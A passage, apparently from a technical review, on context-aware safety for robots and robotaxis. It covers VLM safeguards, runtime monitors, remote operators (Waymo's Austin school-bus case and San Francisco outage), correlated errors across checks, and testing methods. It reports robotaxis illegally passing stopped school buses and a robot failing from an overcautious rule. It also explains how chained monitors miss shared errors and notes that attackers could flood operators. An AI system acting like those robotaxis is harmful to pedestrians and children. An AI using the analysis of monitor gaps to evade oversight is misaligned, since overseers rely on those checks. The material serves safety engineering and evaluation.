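On a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE completed 13 of 15 safe runs and prevented 13 of 15 unsafe ones. The geometric version completed all the safe runs and prevented none of the unsafe ones. One of CORE's four failures came from an overcautious rule. The other three came from misidentifying objects or putting them in the wrong place on the map, errors that better reasoning about context would not have fixed.

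When Ravichandran and colleagues tested the VLM on 100 images, the choice of model and prompt made a large difference to how often it identified safe and unsafe regions correctly.

| VLM and prompt | Safe regions | Unsafe regions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, full prompt | 91% | 85% | 4.1 seconds |
| Gemma 3 27B, without rules for the four relations | 90% | 80% | 4.1 seconds |
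| Gemma 3 27B, without written reasoning | 61% | 77% | 2.8 seconds |
| Gemma 3 12B, full prompt | 83% | 67% | 2.2 seconds |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, full prompt | 77% | 73% | 26.6 seconds |

Removing the written reasoning saved 1.3 seconds but mostly made the robot too restrictive, because the VLM failed to recognise many safe regions. More reasoning wasn't always better, though, as Qwen3-VL reasoned for much longer than Gemma and was less accurate.

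Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation uses an average error rate and ignores how uncertain the VLM is about a particular image. They also say that CORE would need other methods to handle fast vehicles and rules that change over time. The difficulty with changing rules matters most for the hospital robot, because an evacuation changes the rules it should follow.

### Adjusting caution by degrees

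CORE marks each part of the floor as safe or unsafe. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) describes AlphaAdj, which instead uses a VLM to adjust α, the number that sets how quickly a robot may approach an obstacle. The VLM scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the robot should yield to what is ahead. A higher score lowers α and makes the robot more cautious.

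The VLM can't raise α above a cap that the software calculates from the robot's speed and distance to obstacles. If the VLM mistakes a person for a box, the robot behaves at worst like one that uses geometry alone. An overly cautious score makes the robot slower or sends it on a longer route. The cap limits the damage from a context error even if the robot doesn't detect the error.

In simulation, Chen and Chandra put either a person or a harmless object in the same position. AlphaAdj kept 1.55 metres from the person and 1.14 metres from the object, while three controllers that didn't use images treated both alike. Its path around the object was 1.4% longer than that of the geometric version, compared with 5.0% longer for a fixed cautious setting.

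The extra room helped when the person moved unexpectedly. In one cluttered scene, all three comparison controllers hit the person in every trial, but AlphaAdj never did. Chen and Chandra found this scene by trying different movements, so the result shows that the method can prevent a collision but not how often it would. When a person walked steadily across the robot's path in another test, the geometric controller collided at walking speeds from 0.7 to 0.9 metres per second, while AlphaAdj avoided collisions up to 0.85. The researchers also demonstrated the system on a real wheeled robot with one person.

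The small VLM took 0.158 seconds per answer, but its scores were close together: 0.36 for a cardboard box, 0.51 for a person and 0.55 for a hospital bed. GPT-5.6 separated people from objects much more clearly on five pairs of images but was too slow to use while driving.

If the latest score is more than 1.8 seconds old, AlphaAdj discards it and uses the geometric cap alone. The robot can therefore become less cautious when its VLM stops returning scores. When the context is in doubt, keeping the last cautious score or slowing down would be a safer default, as long as the robot isn't blocking anyone.

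### Checking permission while the robot moves

A robot may start an action in a suitable context and continue after the context has changed, so a check before it moves isn't enough. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a separate program that approves each action and then monitors it. The program can change an action's limits, pause it, return the robot to a safe state or ask a human.

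In 1,000 simulated trials per method, this program blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began. An imitation of RoboGuard's two-stage check did equally well, but it had no monitor and so caught none of the violations that arose during an action. Qin and colleagues' monitor caught 61.3% of them. These figures are weak evidence of how real sensors would perform, because the simulation set the chance of detection in advance with a sensitivity parameter for each environment.

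The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. It checked for people only when the robot's settings described the environment as shared with humans, and the researchers supplied that description. If a real robot's settings wrongly described a shared space as one without people, the monitor would not check for them. The designer could avoid this by leaving the check on in every context.

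## Asking a human operator

When a robot can't tell which of several contexts it is in, and no available action suits them all, it can hand the decision to a person. KnowNo's tests assumed that this person always answered correctly. Driverless cars offer better evidence of what happens when the person is slow, busy or wrong, because they already send questions from public roads to remote staff.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's driverless trucks request help in situations such as an unusual road closure. The other replies came from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

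### From trigger to answer

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, describes the process in the most detail. With some additions from the other companies, it works roughly like this:

1. The car's software judges a situation to be ambiguous and sends a request. Waymo's software sometimes does this even when it could proceed confidently.
2. A dispatch system passes the request to a free agent who has the training for that type of question.
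3. The agent examines the scene. At Zoox, staff can see what the software detects and what it intends to do. Motional's cars also send a proposed plan.
4. The agent answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The software compares the advice with the car's current surroundings, then follows, delays or rejects it.

Waymo's reply gives the average time from request to advice only as "a matter of seconds". The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers. Requests it resolves first resemble false alarms, because the car turned out not to need help.

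A robot may also never get an answer. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe without one, for example by pulling off the freeway. A hospital robot could similarly wait in a side room while an operator examined its video and checked the fire panel.

### Advice and remote driving

In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere gives information or advice while the vehicle's software continues to drive. In *remote driving*, that person controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. Network delay matters much more for remote driving. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver with that delay would be steering with an image captured when the car was 4 metres further back.

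The table combines the companies' replies with figures from Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds |
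| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 miles per hour | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, except for a tool that moves a stopped car at 2 miles per hour | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort, to move a car in a bad position. Waymo built its tool to get a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road, and in February 2026 the company wrote that it had used the tool only in training.

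An extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to examine a scene before giving advice, although Markey's office criticises the longer delay between Waymo's cars and its staff in the Philippines. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in five seconds, so wherever the agent sits, the car has to check its surroundings again before it follows any advice.

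An agent who only advises a car can still change which rules it follows, for example by telling it that a bus isn't loading children. Companies present advice as the safer arrangement because the software stays in control, but that is less reassuring when the advice concerns the context.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms, so approaching drivers had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

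Three cars overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car then sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

The car's first response was correct, and escalation replaced it with a wrong one. The NTSB gives only the order of events, but Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the other cars prompted the question. If so, other people's bad driving led the software to escalate a situation it had already read correctly.

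The preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered "No" or describe what was on the agent's screen. The image may have been unclear, the flashing lights may have been dark when the agent looked, or the agent may have made a mistake. Markey's office asks whether network delay contributed. That seems unlikely, because the arms were still out when the car drove past, so a slightly old image would probably have included them. Because of where the agent was located, the case is also not evidence against using overseas staff.

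All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. Waymo writes that its cars refuse unsafe *path* suggestions, such as a route that a cyclist is about to enter. If no child was in the way, driving past the bus could have passed that test, because a check for collisions can't detect that an agent's answer about the context is wrong. This may explain what happened in Austin, but the published facts aren't enough to tell.

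### The wider school-bus incidents

The Austin case was one of many. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By late November, Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents, according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

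Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the problem to a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car would stop for a bus, then move off because the software predicted that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. This was also a context error, but no operator caused it. The software treated a bus that was loading or unloading children as one that the car was blocking.

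Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, before the January incident. The filing doesn't mention remote assistance. The fix made the software prioritize staying still for a bus over clearing the road, which wouldn't necessarily help if an agent had told the car that the signals were off.

The NTSB also added incidents on 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026), on 25 March. It has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

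On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after the fix. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The NTSB's preliminary report describes an agent's answer only in the 12 January case, so it is unclear how often bad advice contributed to the other incidents.

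Waymo maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many violations as human drivers. Too little data has been published to check either claim. Human drivers do often pass school buses illegally. Five did so on East Oltorf Street that morning, and there are about 39.3 million illegal passes a year, according to a survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

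Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. The tracking data would also have been a useful check on the agent, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a video.

### The San Francisco outage

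The agent in the Austin case gave a wrong answer. Three weeks earlier, during a power cut in San Francisco, many answers came too late.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which is correct, but the software sometimes asked a human agent to confirm this before the car crossed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

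According to Fortune, some cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking and didn't cross the intersection, while others stopped in the middle of it. One resident found five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his home. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

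Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. On an ordinary day, cars send requests mostly independently of one another, so a fairly small staff can serve a large fleet. In the outage, the same event caused many cars to send requests at once, a surge that average request rates do little to predict.

The company's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This works like the cross-checks with maps and schedules. Someone establishes once that the power is out, so the cars don't have to request confirmation from an operator at every junction. But this also removes a human check, and any error in the outage data could affect the whole fleet at once.

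In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each request separately can't do this well. Smith also questions whether a car that waits for advice in a traffic lane counts as fully self-driving, since a human driver wouldn't stop there.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose ten operators each spend 30 seconds on a request. Together they can clear 1,200 requests an hour. If 1,500 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and after 20 minutes 100 requests are waiting. The next robot to ask then waits 100/1,200 of an hour, or five minutes.

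The delay also continues after the surge ends. If requests then fall to 900 an hour, the operators reduce the backlog by 300 an hour and need another 20 minutes to clear it.

Queues form even when the operators have enough capacity on average, because requests arrive irregularly. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait if requests come at random and handling times vary widely around 30 seconds:

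| Requests per hour | Share of capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 840 | 70% | 2 seconds |
| 1,080 | 90% | 20 seconds |
| 1,140 | 95% | 50 seconds |

The wait rises steeply as the operators approach full capacity, so a company that staffs for average demand has almost no reserve. The formula is also valid only if waiting doesn't generate further requests. Waiting may have generated more requests in San Francisco, because a car that waits in a junction can block another car, which then needs help as well.

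Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can call in more of them, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. These measures work better for a gradual rise in requests than in the first minutes after a power cut, when the cars are already on the road. An attacker who deliberately makes scenes ambiguous could cause a similar surge in requests.

### What the companies have disclosed

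Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each agent could handle any request in 30 seconds, together they could handle 8,400 an hour, or just under three per vehicle. The 30 seconds is an assumption, because Waymo doesn't publish handling times, and agents can take only the types of request they have trained for, so the real capacity is probably different.

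None of the seven companies told Markey how often their vehicles request help. Waymo wrote that its rate per mile had fallen materially, but treated the figures as trade secrets. It also argued that the raw number is a poor measure of its software, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a reasonable objection to using the number to measure autonomy, but the number still matters for safety, because without it nobody outside the company can estimate how large an event would have to be to overwhelm the staff.

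Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The drop suggests that its software improved at handling obstacles, but these figures are shares of all remote interactions, and the total number could have risen or fallen.

The replies also don't include error rates. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time and immediately withdraws their certification after a mistake, but it doesn't state in its letter how often they are wrong. Markey is working on legislation to regulate remote assistance.

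### How far to trust the answers

Asking helps only if the operator is more accurate than the robot in the scenes the robot asks about. Suppose a robot asks about 100 scenes and always follows the answer, and the operator is right in 95. Asking reduces the robot's errors from 20 to 5 if it would have read 80 scenes correctly by itself, but increases them from 2 to 5 if it would have read 98 correctly. Waymo's software sends some requests even when it could proceed confidently, so Waymo needs either very accurate agents or software that treats their answers as one piece of evidence among several.

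Much of the research on remote operators concerns the design of their workstations. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), 34 people with the professional background that German law requires tried a workstation in simulation and rated its usability favourably. But an operator can like an interface and still misread a scene. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants guided automated vehicles past roadworks in three different ways, with up to four vehicles requesting help at once. They decided where a vehicle should go, which is a different task from deciding what kind of situation it is in.

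*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses a task closer to the Austin agent's. People supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, giving it waypoints when they saw fit. At the same time, they accepted or rejected the robot's labels for pictures of objects it had detected. An operator doing both has to divide attention between the robot's movement and its perception.

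*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, cites research in which supervising more robots increased people's workload and could leave them less aware of what was happening. An agent who spends a few seconds on each car switches tasks constantly, and *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites earlier work in which task switching led to more errors and delays.

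A remote agent may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and monitoring tasks have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and have acted on its incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. These studies tested decision support, not robots, but they suggest that trained agents may be less prone to the bias than paid volunteers online. The Austin agent made the opposite mistake, giving an answer that contradicted the car's decision to stop.

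Operators who watch continuously can also lose concentration, as the Uber operator in Tempe did when she looked at her phone. Most of the companies avoid this by having staff respond to requests instead of watching continuously. The drawback is that the agent hasn't seen what happened before the request. Someone who had been watching East Oltorf Street for a minute would probably have seen the bus stopping and extending its arms.

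Long shifts may add to the problem. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Tesla uses software that detects inattention. The companies' letters contain no data on whether these measures reduce errors. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites research that used eye tracking and behaviour to estimate whether an operator's awareness was high or low during a simulated task with two robots. The estimates were right 74% of the time. That might be accurate enough to suggest a break, but not to decide which answers a robot should accept.

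### Why companies still ask people

People can supply knowledge and take actions that the robot's software can't. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately and stayed where it was. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. After the Cruise collision, by contrast, the car moved off before remote staff could intervene.

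Experiments in search and rescue also support human help, with some qualifications. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* compares fully autonomous robot teams with teams that included people. The operators helped by redirecting robots to cover the ground better and cross difficult terrain, but some of their interventions were unnecessary or harmful. All the operators were experts, so less experienced ones might do worse.

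Requests for help can also improve the software. Motional uses its agents' approved plans as training data, which should reduce the need for help over time. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. This is the company's own figure for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the remote staff contributed. It suggests that their mistakes haven't made the system more dangerous than ordinary driving.

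### Getting better answers

Designers could reduce wrong answers in several ways, but there is little published evidence on how well any of them works for questions about context.

The easiest improvement is to ask a better question. The Austin prompt combined two questions, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would have shown which one the agent meant. A "can't tell" option would let an agent with a poor view say so, much as KnowNo's extra option allows for a right answer that isn't on the list.

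The agent may also benefit from more context, such as a few seconds of video from before the request, which could show flashing lights that are dark in a single frame. Zoox and Motional send the car's own interpretation, which helps the agent understand what the car is about to do but may encourage automation bias. The agent could answer before seeing that interpretation and then compare the two.

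A second operator would catch some mistakes. If each operator is wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.25%. But they would probably look at the same video. If a poor image misleads everyone in 3% of cases, all the operators will be wrong in at least 3%, no matter how many there are. Getting two answers per request would also halve the capacity of the ten operators in the earlier example to 600 requests an hour. It would make sense to reserve second opinions for answers that would let a robot do something riskier than it is doing now.

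Operators could also help the robots that need them most first. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes Fleet-DAgger, a method that directs operators to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. The method assumes that operators can switch between robots instantly and that the network has no delay, so a real control room would probably gain less from it.

The car could also refuse to proceed when its own sensors gave strong evidence that it should stop. An agent could always make it more cautious, but if the agent answered "No" and a stop arm was clearly visible, the car would stay put and ask a second agent. This would probably have prevented the Austin violation if the car's sensors had detected the arms with high confidence, which the NTSB has not yet established.

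Such a rule causes problems when the sensors are wrong or the situation is unusual. A bus might break down with its stop arm extended, and the car would reject correct advice to go around it. Smith speculates that cars in the San Francisco outage could similarly have rejected every suggestion from remote staff. Companies therefore need another way to free a vehicle that rejects advice. Motional may send staff to the scene when its agents can't resolve a situation remotely, and the car stays stopped until the staff arrive.

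## What several safeguards achieve together

Remote operators receive only the scenes that an earlier safeguard has flagged, so even perfect operators can't correct the errors it misses. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 context assignments and gets 2% of them wrong. If a detector flags 80% of the wrong ones and operators correct 95% of those, the share that remains wrong is:

0.02 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.0048, or 0.48%

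Of the original 200 errors, 48 remain. The detector missed 40 of them, and the operators failed to correct the other eight. Perfect operators would still leave 40 errors, whereas a detector that flagged 90% of the original errors would leave 29 with the same operators.

This calculation leaves out correct readings that operators change to wrong ones, as in the Austin school-bus case. If the detector also flags 5% of the 9,800 correct readings, operators receive another 490 scenes. At 95% accuracy, they would get about 25 of these wrong, raising the total number of errors from 48 to about 73.

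The calculation also assumes that operators are as accurate on the robot's errors as on other scenes, but smoke that confuses the robot may confuse the operators too. If their accuracy on these errors falls to 80%, 72 of the original 200 errors remain, not counting any that the operators introduce.

### When two checks miss the same errors

A second check helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose each check misses 10% of wrong readings, so the first misses 100 out of 1,000. If the checks are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, and together they miss 1% of wrong readings. If the second instead misses half of those 100, together they miss 50, or 5%.

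The second check misses 100 of the 1,000 readings in both cases, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the difference. The designer has to run both checks on the same scenes and measure the last term of this formula:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

A *shared error* is a mistake that two checks both make because they use the same input, training data or assumptions. For example, two VLMs that examine the same image of a hallway both have no information about what is outside the frame.

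### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish State Railways switched signals to red if two programs disagreed. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

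*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

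Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program succeeded on 99.9% of all inputs, so it would have seemed an excellent check on the Virginia program. Comparing their outputs might still have exposed some of the failures, because Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even if the wrong outputs differed.

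Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer after rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. An ambiguous hallway could affect separately trained models in the same way.

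The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it doesn't work. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair accused these critics of inaccuracy.

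Independence is also hard to establish by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. Even to show with 95% confidence that two checks together miss less than 1% of a robot's errors, a tester needs about 300 wrong readings, each caught by at least one check. If the robot gets 2% of its readings wrong, collecting that many errors takes about 15,000 scenes.

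### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
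|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These figures measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. Most HuggingFace questions had ten possible answers, which gave the models more chances to disagree. If a robot chooses only between "drill" and "real emergency", comparing two models can't expose a mistake they both make, because they must give the same wrong answer.

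Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company, architecture and size. Replacing both of a robot's models with better ones should therefore reduce the total number of errors, but may make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing the two models' answers. When one model judged others, it also overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct if it had made the same mistake.

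The best recent evidence on VLMs comes from *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which compared 17 models from eight families on three collections of questions about images. Models in a family usually share an architecture, training data and training methods. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. If two checks that each miss 10% of errors had these correlations, they would both miss about 7.0% of errors if they came from the same family and 5.8% if they came from different families. Using different families would help, but the checks would still miss far more together than the 1% expected if they were independent.

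Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were statistically equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On the largest collection, a vote weighted by each model's accuracy was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Giving each model family one vote recovered about a third of the accuracy lost on those questions, but lowered accuracy on the much larger group of easier questions, which cancelled the gain. More complicated voting rules did better overall, but by less than one percentage point on that collection.

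*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that the errors of vision-language models (VLMs) with different architectures had low correlation on college-level questions. However, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained VLMs ignored the image and confidently gave the same wrong answer. It also found that a model's confidence and its sensitivity to the image flagged partly different errors, so two measurements of one model can sometimes complement each other.

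A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a text-only study, found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting doesn't show which one.

A robot could instead ask an operator whenever its models disagree. In Bugaud's largest collection, all 17 models were wrong at once on only 1.1% of questions, so this rule would rarely miss an error. But on about 57% of questions, some models were right and others wrong, so the robot would have to ask more than half the time.

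### The cost of checking mostly correct readings

Because most readings are correct, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real warnings. Suppose 100 of 10,000 readings are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. It raises 90 real warnings and 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its warnings are real.

If the robot reads its context every ten seconds, 10,000 readings take nearly 28 hours, and a warning comes about every three minutes. If the robot stops for 30 seconds while an operator handles each warning, the stops add up to 4.9 hours, of which 4.1 are for readings that were correct. Ten such robots would need between two and three operators if each operator is to be busy no more than 70% of the time.

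As the robot makes fewer mistakes, a smaller share of warnings are real. If only 0.1% of readings are wrong, the same detector raises nine real warnings and about 500 false alarms. An operator who confirms fifty correct readings in a row may well approve the next one without looking closely, so their accuracy could fall as the robot improves.

A second check can reduce either the misses or the false alarms, depending on how the designer combines it with the first. The table uses the original 10,000 readings, 100 of which are wrong, and assumes that the two checks are independent and have the same error rates.

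| Rule for raising a warning | Errors caught | False alarms | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Either of two checks | 99 | 965 | 9% |
| Both checks | 81 | 25 | 77% |

Asking an operator only when both checks raise a warning would save a lot of operator time but increase missed errors from ten to 19. The robot could also slow down whenever either check raises a warning. Slowing down uses no operator time, but it delays the robot and may be unsuitable in an evacuation.

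### Tests of several safeguards together

Few studies measure what each safeguard adds to the others. The AESOP and CORE papers tested some components separately and compared the complete systems with simpler ones, but neither measured how often two safeguards missed the same context error.

*CT-SAFR* (2026) comes closer. It describes a simulated robot whose reasoning passes through structural, physical and semantic checks, and reports the share of unsafe outputs with different checks switched on. The last column shows the share expected if the checks worked independently, based on the results for each check alone.

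| Checks in use | Unsafe outputs | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | n/a |
| Structural | 14.5% | n/a |
| Physical | 9.3% | n/a |
| Semantic | 11.2% | n/a |
| Physical and semantic | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Structural and semantic | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Structural and physical | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| All three | 2.4% | 4.5% |

Two of the pairs perform about as well as independence predicts, but the structural and physical checks together let through more unsafe outputs than the physical check alone. Adding a check shouldn't have that effect if it only removes bad outputs. In this system, a rejection makes the robot reason again, which could produce a new unsafe output, but that doesn't explain why all three checks together did so much better than independence predicts. The results suggest that the checks complement one another, but another team should reproduce them before a designer relies on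 the exact figures.

*LabGuard* (2026) tested guards for laboratory robots on a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. A filter on the robot's movements accounted for most of the reduction in violations. The violation measure was 0.9 with the filter alone and 0.6 with the full system. The robot completed 30% of its attempts with the filter alone and 40% with the full system. These rates are low partly because the controller was deliberately weak. All the published success rates are multiples of 10%, so there may have been as few as ten attempts per version.

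The clearest example of a complete chain comes from aviation. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, placed three monitors around a program that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

1. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the designers planned for.
2. The second checks whether the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail or number of edges is unusual compared with the training images.
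3. The third compares the program's activations with those recorded during correct detections.

The first two monitors run before the program, so they can reject an image without waiting for the program's answer. The monitors also cover different problems. Fog or noise in an image doesn't change the recorded position, so only the second and third monitors might detect it.

About a fifth of the images caused errors, and the three monitors together rejected roughly half of those. They also wrongly rejected about three images in ten, so most of their rejections were false alarms. Dario and colleagues deliberately used a simple monitor for unusual images, and more sophisticated ones might do better. The study concerns errors in locating a runway, but it shows that monitors with different inputs can still miss half of the errors.

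### What a fair test needs

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that apply to both a single safeguard and a chain. *Safety gain* is the danger that the safeguard removes, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful work the robot loses. If every context error were equally dangerous, the chain at the start of this section would remove errors in 1.52% of all readings (its safety gain) and leave errors in 0.48% (its residual hazard).

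Errors are rarely equally dangerous, so Guerin and colleagues let the tester weight each one by its consequences. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement may cause no harm, while the same mistake at a crossing could kill someone. Safety gain can also be negative. For example, a safeguard that often stops a hospital robot in an escape route could make an evacuation more dangerous than it would be without one.

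*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes tests that replay the same scenarios with and without a monitor. To test a chain of safeguards, the tester could also remove one at a time. Every check should run on every scene during the test, even if an earlier check has already stopped the robot. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether a later check would have caught the same error.

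People should label each scene with its true context, using information the robot may lack, such as the fire panel's record. Measuring task success alone isn't enough, because a robot that misreads an evacuation may still deliver its supplies.

Results for rare contexts should be reported separately, because safeguards can fail completely in those contexts and still have a good average. To show with 95% confidence that a chain of safeguards misses less than 10% of the errors a robot makes in evacuations, testers need about 30 such errors, all of them caught. A robot that misreads one evacuation in ten would have to go through about 300 evacuations to make that many errors, so most of the evacuations would have to be simulated.

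Some of the attackers should know how all the safeguards work. They should also be able to change the robot's instructions and the signs, sounds and images it receives.

In tests, real operators should answer requests from several robots at once through a realistic network and interface. They should also receive a realistic proportion of false alarms, because operators may be more careful when half of the warnings are real than when 15% are. The scene should keep changing while the robot waits for a slower model or an operator, so that an answer can arrive too late.

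Finally, the test should count safe tasks that the robot refuses, abandons or completes late. Without this count, a robot that never moves would get a perfect score because it has no collisions.

### What current benchmarks measure

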